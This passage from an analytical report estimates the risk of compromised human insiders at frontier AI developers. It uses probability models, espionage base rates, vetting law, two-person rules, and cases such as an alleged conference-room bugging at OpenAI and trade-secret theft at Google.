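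## How the chance of a compromised insider rises with the number of people

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo imagined the head of a frontier developer who gives 50 employees full read access to the model weights and is 98 percent sure that each of them won't steal a copy. The chance that none of them steals a copy is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance of at least one theft. Nevo thought even 98 percent was generous, because a thief could bribe or extort an employee or appeal to their ideology, and he did not believe that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that sure of them.

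The same calculation works for any number of people. Suppose that *n* people have access, that each has the same chance *p* of becoming compromised in a given year, and that one person's fate has no bearing on another's. One person stays sound with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The yearly chance of at least one compromised insider is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

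| People with access | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

While *n* × *p* is small, two insiders are very unlikely to be compromised in the same year, so *P* is close to *n* × *p* and rises almost in proportion to the number of people. The curve then flattens, because an extra person makes a difference only in years when nobody else is compromised. At a *p* of 1 in 1,000, the first person adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and the 1,001st adds less than 0.04.

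This flattening matters more for weights than for methods. One thief is enough to lose the weights, so a second hardly matters. But five insiders in different teams can reveal more methods than one can, and the expected number of compromised people keeps rising in proportion to headcount, reaching five among 5,000 people if *p* is 1 in 1,000.

A firm with five times as many insiders as its rival has about the same risk if its *p* is a fifth as high. The actual value of *p* determines whether that is achievable and whether any of these risks is large enough to worry about.

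### How often cleared Americans become spies

PERSEREC, a research centre in the US defence department, probably has the best public record of insiders who spied. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used it to study 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 are known to have held a security clearance when they started, which is about 1.4 new cases a year among clearance holders.

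The number of people who could have spied is less certain. According to *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the US government had no complete count of clearance holders until 2010. An official estimate put the number at 3.2 million in 1993, and the total for 2012 was 4.9 million. FAS later reported 5.1 million for 2013 and 4.5 million for 2014. If the average over the whole period was about 4 million, roughly 1 clearance holder in 3 million became a known spy each year. At that rate, the chance that a developer with 5,000 insiders would have one become a known spy in a given year is under 0.2 percent.

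This is certainly too low, because it covers only discovered spies. Herbig wrote that other cases undoubtedly remain undiscovered or secret. Discovery can take decades. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983. She became a lawyer for several US government agencies, and her case became public only in 2013. Theodore Hall never faced charges for passing secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviets, and George Koval's spying at Oak Ridge became widely known only about 60 years later. Some people who began spying in the 2000s are probably still missing from the count.

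The figure also covers only new spies. Someone who spies for ten years is a compromised insider for all ten, and 18 percent of Herbig's post-1990 group spied for at least five years. Many clearance holders have no access to classified information. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office of the US Director of National Intelligence, counted 4.2 million people eligible for a clearance, of whom 2.9 million had access. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, put the eligible population at about 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, of whom only 2.2 to 2.4 million had access. Leaving out people without access might double the estimated rate.

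These corrections would have to be enormous to reach the rates in the table. For the true rate to be 1 in 10,000, about 400 clearance holders would have had to become spies each year, about 280 times the number in the record. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would need 4,000 new spies a year. It seems unlikely that the US government missed even nearly 400 new spies a year for 26 years, though nobody can rule it out.

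Laboratory staff could still have a much higher *p* than the average clearance holder. The government investigates people before it clears them, and a spy risks a long prison sentence. Robert Hoffman, a retired navy submariner, got 30 years for leaving secrets for what he thought was Russian intelligence. More importantly, foreign intelligence services have little interest in most of the 4 million clearance holders. Suppose that only 1 percent of them knew anything as valuable as a frontier model, and that all 37 known spies came from that 1 percent. The rate for this group would be about 1 in 28,000, not counting undiscovered spies. The trusted staff of a frontier developer probably resemble this group more than they resemble the average clearance holder.

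Herbig's count also leaves out unwitting insiders, such as honest people whose passwords somebody stole.

### How often conspirators talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate something close to *p* from leaks, in order to work out how long a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. He assumed that each participant had a small, constant chance of exposing it in any year. He used the insider formula but treated 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ as the yearly rate of leaks rather than as the chance of at least one, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t* × rate). The two versions give similar results when leaks are rare. They diverge for very large groups, because the yearly chance in Grimes's version cannot exceed about 63 percent, even if somebody is certain to talk.

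Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by the time of exposure, and solved for *p*.

| Secret | People he assumed knew | Years until exposure | Implied *p* | Yearly risk with 200 people | Yearly risk with 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's internet surveillance programme, PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 245,000 | 0.08% | 2% |
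| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 | 0.08% | 2% |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 | 5% | 71% |

The estimates depend heavily on how many people knew the secret, and Grimes chose high numbers to keep *p* low. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, and for Tuskegee he used the modern officer corps of the whole US Public Health Service. For the FBI case he used 500, but only 28 agents worked on the discredited hair analysis, and using 28 would raise *p* to about 1 in 230. Grimes also calculated that *p* would be about 1 in 47,000 if the secret had lasted 66 years, the time since the laboratory opened. He had good reasons for rejecting the longer period, but choices that sound defensible can change the estimate for a single case by a factor of 200.

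Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected to the whole approach because nobody can list the secrets that people have kept successfully, so nobody knows what share of secrets come out. This is a serious problem for Grimes's claim to have found a conservative lower bound. His large head counts push *p* down, but choosing only secrets that failed pushes it up, and we can't tell from his three cases which effect is bigger. Hagen also pointed out that some people keep secrets professionally, and that compartmentalisation limits what any one of them can give away.

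Hagen also objected that leaks often fail to expose a conspiracy because the public doesn't believe them or pays no attention. This objection is weaker for AI developers, because a thief who receives a copy of the weights doesn't need anyone else to believe it is real.

Grimes also made a mathematical mistake. He applied a formula for constant rates to conspiracies whose members gradually die, and got a curve on which the chance that the secret had *already* come out fell over time. In a *Correction* (2016), he replaced the formula and said that his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of conspirators, as the journal's handling editor had expected. One critic replied in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that if a major error leaves the conclusion unchanged, one has to wonder about the method. A later version of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature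 of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected formula. But the correction doesn't address the model's reliance on only three cases or its assumption that leaks are independent.

The leakers in Grimes's cases also wanted the public to know about what they saw as wrongdoing. Someone who sells weights to a foreign government has different motives and tries to stay hidden. A developer whose staff think it is behaving badly might have a high rate of leaks to journalists and a low rate of theft. Grimes's figures are probably a better guide to leaks than to theft.

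### Unequal access and a recruiter with a choice

The formula assumes everyone has the same access, which is rarely true. A more realistic version multiplies each person's chance of becoming compromised by the chance that they could then reach the weights. For example, a developer might have 4,000 employees, 20 of whom can copy the weights directly, and a *p* of 1 in 1,000 for everyone. If the other 3,980 have no way in at all, the yearly risk is 2 percent. If each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a way in, the risk is nearly 6 percent. If that chance is above about 1 in 200, the 3,980 together add more risk than the 20 with direct access.

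Official lists of trusted people leave out many who could betray secrets. Of Herbig's 67 post-1990 offenders, 29 held no clearance when they began. Among all offenders since 1947 who began without a clearance, the largest group had an accomplice with access. Others relied on their memories of an old job, stole papers or passed on unclassified material. Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a transcription company in Washington, had no clearance, but his employer let him help destroy classified testimony. He took some home and offered it to the Soviets.

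The formula also leaves out how an attacker chooses a target. Suppose that 1 employee in 100 would agree to help a foreign intelligence service, and that the service can safely approach only one person a year. If it chooses at random, its chance of success is 1 percent at a firm of any size. If it can tell in advance who would agree, it succeeds whenever the firm employs at least one such person. The chance of that is 18 percent with 20 employees and 87 percent with 200. A large staff therefore helps a recruiter mainly by offering more people to choose from, and only if the recruiter can judge who is likely to agree.

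About 60 percent of the spies in Herbig's recent group volunteered, and foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the 67. Volunteers may be over-represented among known spies, because many of them walk into embassies that the FBI is watching, as Jeffries did. The simple formula works fairly well for volunteers, since each extra employee is another person who might decide to sell secrets.

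### Shared grievances, stolen passwords and detection

Employees of one firm read the same news and have the same managers, so a single event can turn several of them against it, and their chances of betraying it are not independent. For example, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, killed her in October 1984, a few months after she sent the Indian army into the Golden Temple, Sikhism's holiest shrine.

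For the same average risk, a shared grievance makes a firm less likely to have any compromised insiders in a given year, but more likely to have two at once. Suppose that *p*, the yearly chance that a given insider is compromised, is 1 in 10,000 in nine years out of ten, but 1 in 100 in the tenth, when a scandal turns part of the staff against the firm. The average is about 1 in 900. With 1,000 insiders, the yearly chance of at least one compromised person averages 19 percent, compared with 66 percent if they faced the average risk every year, because more of the compromises fall in the same years. In a team of 20, the chance of having two at once averages 0.17 percent a year instead of 0.02 percent. Assuming that insiders are compromised independently therefore overstates the risk to a firm that one insider can rob, but understates it for a firm that relies on two-party authorisation.

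For theft of credentials from honest staff, *p* is different and probably much higher. Nevo told Rodriguez about a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. He was sure that if somebody left one on a technology firm's cable shelf, an employee would plug it in. If 1 employee in 100 falls for such a trick each year, a firm with 200 people has an 87 percent chance of an incident that year, and a firm with 1,000 is almost certain to have one. At this rate, growing from 200 to 1,000 people hardly matters, because the smaller firm already has to assume that an attacker will get into somebody's account.

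A compromised software update puts the same flaw in every machine that installs it, so multiplying one employee's risk by the number of employees makes no sense for this kind of attack. From 2019, hackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in software updates from the company SolarWinds. According to Nevo, 18,000 organisations received the back door, the attackers used it to install further malware at more than 200 of them, and about 14 months passed before anyone noticed.

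A compromised insider must also go undetected long enough to take something. If the security team stops a share *d* of them in time, the relevant rate falls from *p* to *p* × (1 − *d*). A developer with 200 insiders that stops nine in ten compromised ones has about the same risk as one with 20 insiders that stops none. The authorities intercepted 28 percent of Herbig's recent group before they passed anything on, but that figure covers only known spies. Risk also accumulates over time. At a constant rate, 200 people over five years are as risky as 1,000 people in one year, so a small developer that keeps the same valuable secret for longer loses part of its advantage.

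### What changes when a theft needs two people

With two-party authorisation, a thief needs at least two compromised insiders. If any two will do, the yearly chance of there being at least two is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, where the last term subtracts the chance of there being exactly one. The table below uses a *p* of 1 in 1,000. Its last column shows a stricter rule, in which a separate group of five people has to approve every request.

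| People with access | One insider is enough | Any two insiders are enough | One insider and one of five approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 96% | 0.5% |

If any two insiders can approve each other's requests, the two-person rule cuts the risk of theft by a factor of about 100 for a team of 20 but barely reduces it for a pool of 5,000. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the pool, from 190 among 20 people to 19,900 among 200. Going from 20 people to 200 therefore makes a theft by two insiders more than 90 times as likely, compared with about nine times for a theft by one.

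A fixed group of approvers removes most of that dependence, because a thief has to compromise one of the same five people however many researchers the firm hires. But those five must be able to keep up with the requests. If the firm adds approvers as it grows, its risk moves back towards the figures in the middle column.

The middle column overstates the danger in one respect, because two compromised insiders may work for different countries and never learn about each other. But it leaves out other things that increase the danger. An insider can recruit a colleague. If the chance of recruiting one who can approve requests is 1 in 20, the risk for a team of 20 rises from 0.02 percent to about 0.1 percent. An attacker who has taken over the firm's laptops may also be able to use two people's accounts as easily as one.

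In Herbig's recent group, friends or relatives recruited 11 of the 27 spies who did not volunteer. But the typical partnership would not have defeated a two-party rule, because only one member had access. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for 30 years with his wife Gwendolyn, who copied out his notes but worked in a bookshop and a bank. Marta Velazquez recruited Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba, but the two worked for different agencies, so neither could have approved the other's requests. These cases suggest that two colleagues in the same approval chain rarely conspire, though few of the spies had any reason to find a second approver.

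### Guards are insiders too

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could make a plant less secure, for three reasons. Each new guard might be working with the terrorists, and one such guard could disable the whole defence (a common-mode error). Guards may also work less hard when they expect colleagues to cover for them (social shirking), and people who feel better protected may take more risks (overcompensation).

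In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, his reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect each other's performance, but thought Sagan had not shown that plants should stop adding them. His main objection was that nobody knew how strong the effects were. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is therefore most effective with two guards and useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. The best size is then five guards, and the force's effectiveness declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force quickly becomes almost perfectly effective as guards are added, and stays that way for well over a dozen guards.

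Bunn also argued that larger forces can deal with insiders better. A small team may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 should make little difference. The point about outnumbering a traitor doesn't apply well to model weights, because 19 honest engineers can't stop a twentieth from copying a file unless the system requires their approval.

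*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that his argument is coherent but adds no evidence about how real guards behave.

Sagan's warning is more worrying for small AI developers than for large ones. Suppose that ten new security staff get access to the weights and each carries the same *p* as everyone else. In a firm with 1,000 insiders, they offset the risk they add if they reduce the others' risk by 1 percent. In a firm with 20, they have to cut it by half. If a firm with 20 insiders met RAND's benchmark of at least two dozen security staff by adding 24 people with access to the weights, they would add more risk than they could remove, even if they stopped every theft by the other 20. A small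 firm can avoid this by giving its security team no access to the weights, but somebody has to administer the systems that hold them.

Bunn also suggested that *p* can rise with *n*, because facilities that hire guards in a hurry may check them less carefully and accept weaker candidates. Interviews at some American nuclear plants after 2001 suggested that this was happening. The formula uses the same *p* for the five-hundredth employee as for the fiftieth, which may not be right for a firm that hired most of its staff last year.

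### What data would pin down the rate

The most useful figures would be how many people had each kind of access, how long they had it, and how many became compromised, including those the developer quietly dismissed. Developers could pool these figures anonymously. They could also report how often outsiders try to recruit their staff, which would help separate the number of attempts from the share that succeed.

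Even with complete figures, settling the question would take a long time. By a standard statistical rule, if no cases occur in *N* person-years, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 in *N*. Showing that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 person-years without a case. If all frontier developers together gave 2,000 people access to their weights, that would take 15 years if they noticed every case, and 30 years if they noticed only half.

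Tests could produce some of the answers sooner. Bunn wanted plants to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance by running mock attacks designed by independent teams. A developer could estimate *d* by asking a few trusted employees to behave like thieves and counting how many its security team catches. Simulated phishing already shows how many honest people will hand over a password. Measuring how many would accept a bribe is much harder, because a realistic test would require the developer to try to corrupt its own staff.

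The rate may also change while people are still measuring it. In the 1980s, about five clearance holders a year are known to have started spying, more than three times the later average. This was partly because of a wave of young servicemen who tried to sell secrets, though most of them failed. A developer's *p* could rise just as quickly if a foreign government decided that the developer's next model was worth stealing.

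## Rapid hiring and the limits of staff vetting

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 4,500 by March 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI wanted about 8,000 employees by the end of the year.

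| Developer | Date | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2023 | about 770 |
| OpenAI | Mid-2025 | over 3,000 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (reported plan) | about 8,000 |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 |

Headcount is harder to track at other developers. Alphabet and Meta publish headcounts for the whole company, and most of their employees don't build frontier models. xAI is now part of SpaceX. AI groups also don't always grow. Meta's had just under 3,000 people in October 2025, after cutting about 600 jobs, according to press reports.

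### How new the staff are

If a firm doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its staff at the end of the year joined during it. The share is higher if any of the original staff leave. A firm that starts with 100 people, loses 20 of them and finishes with 200 has 120 new people, or 60 percent of its staff.

Anthropic has grown faster than that. If its growth since 2024 was steady, its headcount doubled about every eight and a half months, and roughly 63 percent of its staff had been there for less than a year. Even if growth was uneven, at least 82 percent of the staff must have joined since the end of 2024. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that this put him in the top 30 percent of the company's staff by tenure.

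New staff are a security problem partly because their colleagues don't know how they usually behave, and so can't easily tell when they are behaving oddly. At a fast-growing firm, many of those colleagues and managers are new too. But this problem comes from the rate of growth, and a small firm can grow just as quickly. If a start-up grows from 20 people to 60 in a year, two-thirds of its staff are new. If Anthropic stopped growing tomorrow, most of its staff would have been there for more than a year within months.

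A large developer does have more people to check. Anthropic's growth required at least 4,360 hires in 21 months, or about ten every working day. If a careful check took 20 hours, the firm would have needed about 26 full-time investigators, who would cost under $8 million a year at $300,000 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives Anthropic's personnel expenses as $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026, so the investigators would add about a thousandth to its staff costs.

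The same article reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million in a year. If security spending per employee had stayed the same, that spending would have fallen by nearly four-fifths as a share of revenue. Rapid hiring has therefore raised the total cost of vetting without making it harder for the firm to afford. The more serious limit is that vetting can discover little.

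### New salespeople and new insiders

Headcount figures don't show how many employees can access the model weights. The Straits Times listed product development, engineering, research and sales as the main areas for OpenAI's new hires. Few people in sales or product development need access to the weights.

RAND's SL3 limit of 50 people working directly with the weights was equal to about 5 percent of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024 and under 1 percent in September 2026. Anthropic may have kept to that limit, or it may have let the group grow in line with headcount, which would have taken it from 50 people to about 280 over that period.

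Security staff are one group of potential insiders that probably does have to grow. Under RAND's benchmark of 5 percent of headcount, a firm with 940 people would have 47 security staff and one with 5,300 would have 265. A developer in Anthropic's position would have had to add 218 in 21 months. Bunn worried about this kind of hurried hiring at nuclear plants.

### What a private employer can find out

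In its registration statement, Anthropic warns investors that someone might get a job there under a false identity, or that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies write such warnings broadly, so they aren't evidence that either thing has happened. Vetting is much better suited to the first problem. A firm can inspect documents, call previous employers and insist on meeting applicants in person, which makes it harder for impostors to get hired, such as the North Korean workers who take remote jobs under other people's names. But vetting applicants can't detect pressure that begins after they join.

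Most of the leading American developers have their main offices in California, where the law gives employers much less power than government investigators have.

| Subject of the check | Private employer in California | Government, for a top-secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Only after a conditional job offer, and usually only the last seven years of convictions | The full record, including arrests |
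| Finances | A credit report, if the job involves trade secrets | Credit, tax debts and unexplained wealth |
| Foreign contacts | Whatever the applicant chooses to disclose | Detailed answers, with criminal penalties for lying |
| Character | Mostly references whom the applicant suggests | Interviews with people whom the investigator chooses |
| Lie detector | Illegal for screening in nearly all private jobs | Compulsory at some agencies |
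| After hiring | The firm's own monitoring | Continuing checks against government databases |

An applicant has to consent in writing before a background-check company compiles a report, and the employer has to show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Private employers can't search intelligence files, so they may hire someone the FBI is already watching.

Spies are so rare that even good vetting would have difficulty finding them. Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 works for a foreign intelligence service, and that vetting flags half of these spies and 1 percent of honest candidates. Among 4,360 candidates, it would flag about 44 honest people and probably no spies. A firm that investigated everyone flagged would investigate about 200 honest people for each spy it found. The ratio is the same for a small firm, though one with 40 candidates might have nobody to investigate.

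### Nationality and official clearances

Some Trump administration officials consider Chinese employees of AI companies a security risk, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. A developer that turned these applicants away for being Chinese would usually be breaking the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff to reject people because of their national origin, and immigration law extends the ban to firms with 4 to 14 staff, so a small closed team gets no useful exemption.

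An employer can still insist on citizenship where a law or government contract requires it, and a national-security exception covers some jobs that need a clearance. Export rules may require a licence before a firm shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, but they don't treat permanent residents as foreign. A developer can also ask every applicant about outside jobs, investments and work for foreign governments, as long as it treats the answers consistently.

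Citizenship is not much of a safeguard. All 209 people in Herbig's study of espionage were Americans. Because the study left out foreign employees, it can't be used to judge whether they are more likely to spy, but a developer that hired only citizens would still need to protect itself against spying by its staff.

A private firm can't grant or buy government clearances for its staff. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the firm for a particular piece of work that requires classified information. The government then investigates individual employees, who must be citizens, with rare exceptions. In 2024 and 2025, a top-secret clearance typically took about eight months and a secret one more than four.

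At a firm that doubles steadily every year, 37 percent of the staff have been there for less than eight months. If the firm wanted everyone to hold a top-secret clearance, and each clearance took eight months, more than a third of its employees would be waiting for one at any given time. Clearing only 50 people with access to the weights is much more practical, provided those 50 don't change often. The developer could still hire people quickly and give them access to the weights only after they are cleared.

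### A recorder in a conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives met, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty.

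As of late November 2026, the case had not become an espionage case. On 24 November, a judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The previous week, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at the hearing, they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The court set his trial for 20 January, though the defence planned to ask for a delay.

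Prosecutors say one of the engineer's devices held 540 recordings. Dozens were of OpenAI meetings in September, and many of these covered possible trade secrets, according to the filing described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His lawyers have called him an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian-language report citing the Financial Times.

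OpenAI said it had no indication that the former engineer charged with bugging its conference room had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product team engineer, and he had no authority to use the room. He may never have had access to the weights. But almost anyone who can enter an office can leave a $24 recorder in it, so the insiders able to record a conversation may include everyone in the building. If the allegations are true, this is a case where total headcount matters even at a developer that guards its weights well.

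Ordinary vetting would probably have turned up little to worry about. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years, held degrees from MIT and Berkeley, had worked at Meta for five years and had been a permanent resident since 2020. The Los Angeles Times also found him listed as a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm. An employer could lawfully ask about such a position, but many engineers advise investors and very few of them hide microphones, so it would have been weak evidence of a security risk.

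Monitoring worked better than vetting, though it was slow. Antena 3 reported that a routine check found the device. The Justice Department says the device was installed on about 28 September, so the recordings from earlier in the month probably came from another device or an earlier installation. The room had no camera, but OpenAI installed one after the discovery and, according to the complaint, filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. OpenAI said AI helped it to identify him. A team of 20 might not search its meeting rooms, but it would also have fewer meetings that most of its staff weren't supposed to hear.

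### Two engineers with access to the files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. In 2024 a grand jury indicted him for stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024) reported that the FBI found more than 500 confidential files in his personal accounts. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

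The indictment accused Ding of taking secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers, but not model weights. Google's size doesn't explain much, because Ding's job gave him access to the material and he could have held a similar job at a much smaller firm. A background check in 2019 could not have found a Chinese job offer that he received in 2022.

According to the indictment, Ding copied text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account for about a year before Google noticed. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at an American office while Ding was in China, so Google's entry records wrongly showed him at work.

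xAI's dispute with Xuechen Li is a civil case, and its claims are allegations. Li joined xAI in early 2024, within a year of its founding. In August 2025 xAI sued him, claiming that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that he had renamed files and deleted logs to hide it. xAI described the files only in general terms, so it is unclear whether they included any weights. It says it discovered the copying within weeks, which suggests that its monitoring worked, though too late to stop the files leaving.

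If xAI is right, the case counts against the idea that a small team is safe because its members know each other. Li joined when xAI was still young and had been there for well over a year. Neither vetting nor familiarity would have revealed a plan that he apparently formed when he decided to change jobs.

In all three cases, the earliest known misconduct, proven or alleged, came more than a year after the man was hired. Ding had been at Google for about three years when he began uploading files. These cases suggest that a developer should repeat its checks and monitor how staff use their access, instead of relying on vetting done before they joined. Three cases are too few to show that new hires are safe, and a spy who takes a job on false pretences may well act sooner.

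### Pay as a safeguard

A developer can also deter betrayal by giving employees equity, since people with millions of dollars in company stock should be harder to bribe. IBTimes UK put the gain on Anthropic's outstanding stock options at $98.2 billion as of 30 June 2026, about half of it in options that holders could already exercise. Early employees probably hold far more equity than recent hires, so rapid hiring increases the share of staff with less to lose.

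Giving employees stock doesn't always help security. xAI says Li sold about $7 million of his shares before he left. AP's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* reported that, according to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture, and Alfozan replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Stock that vests only after several years encourages employees to stay, including those already planning to leave.

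### Teaching staff to recognise an approach

OpenAI trains its employees to expect spies. Mint described one scenario from the training, in which a stranger with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground and keeps asking about work. Other warnings concern offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and attempts at seduction. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners or kitchen staff are working for someone else. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

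This training is aimed mostly at honest people who might reveal something by accident. It should make them less likely to talk to the stranger at the playground, but it won't deter an employee who wants to sell secrets. OpenAI was already giving these warnings before Alfozan's arrest.

Nobody has published evidence on how well the training works, and we don't know how common the threat is. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats, told the Journal that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there", but the article gives no basis for the number. Aviv Nahum's question about whether developers' control of insider risk was growing as fast as their staff is a good one, although he sells software for detecting that risk.

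Training employees to report suspicious approaches may be more useful at a large developer. If ten employees report the same friendly stranger, the security team can infer that someone is targeting the firm. A developer with 20 employees can train everyone in an afternoon, but it may receive only one report of that stranger, from an employee who is unsure whether it matters.

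## Internal tools, shared code and AI agents

How much damage an insider can do depends on which of the developer's internal systems their account can reach. A developer keeps its code in repositories, which store every version of each file. Its staff talk in a chat program such as Slack, which archives old messages. Researchers try out new models in test environments, often called sandboxes, that are meant to isolate the models from everything else. Many of these systems exchange data through service accounts, which are for programs rather than people.

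A team of 20 needs most of these things too, and some of them grow even if the firm hires no one. A chat archive gets longer every day, and a service account can stay open for years after its project ends. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that developers also run models the public never sees, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers trained to misbehave. It recommends keeping an inventory of these models and checking which internal systems each one can reach.

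### How the number of possible links grows

A firm with *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between them, because each system could connect to *n* − 1 others and each link joins two systems. Ten systems have 45 possible links, and 100 systems have 4,950. A firm with 100 systems therefore has 110 times as many possible links that an intruder might be able to use as a firm with ten.

Segmentation keeps most of those links closed by dividing a network into parts and letting data pass between them only at a few controlled points. If a firm divides 100 systems into ten groups of ten, leaves every link open inside each group, and connects the groups only through one gateway each, it has 450 links inside the groups and 45 between the gateways. The total of 495 is a tenth of the possible number.

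Closing nine links in ten may still not be enough, because an intruder can move through several systems in turn. Someone who gets past the gateways in this example can reach all 100 systems. A standard result about random networks shows that how many systems an intruder can reach depends heavily on the average number of links per system. If any two systems have a 1 percent chance of being linked, a firm with 50 systems averages about half a link per system, and an intruder in one system can reach about one other on average. A firm with 300 systems averages about three links per system, and about 94 percent of its systems form one connected network that an intruder could cross.

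In that example, growth turns a fairly safe firm into a very exposed one. If the security team holds the average at three links per system, however, the connected share stays at about 94 percent whether the firm has 300 systems or 3,000. These percentages are only illustrations, because real links aren't random and many carry only certain kinds of request. But a large developer's disadvantage depends mostly on whether each system gains more links as the firm adds systems, and developers don't publish figures for that.

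### OpenAI's shared repository

In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation of OpenAI's internal security. Five people familiar with the company said that it stored most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

Firms like monorepos because they make it easier to work across many projects at once, but they also make it hard to restrict who reads what. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that GitHub, which hosts OpenAI's monorepo, applies an app's read permissions to a whole repository. A firm can require particular people to approve changes to one part of the code, but it can't use those controls to hide that part from everyone else with access to the repository.

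Read access to a monorepo grows much faster than the firm does. Suppose a developer has ten projects with ten engineers each. If engineers can read only their own project's code, the developer grants 100 permissions. In a monorepo, all 100 engineers can read all ten projects, which amounts to 1,000 permissions. If the developer doubles to 20 projects and 200 engineers, the total rises to 200 with separate repositories and 4,000 with a monorepo. Each engineer with monorepo access can now read 20 projects instead of 10, so there is a diseconomy of scale in protecting any methods the code contains. But the developer can avoid it by moving sensitive projects out of the monorepo.

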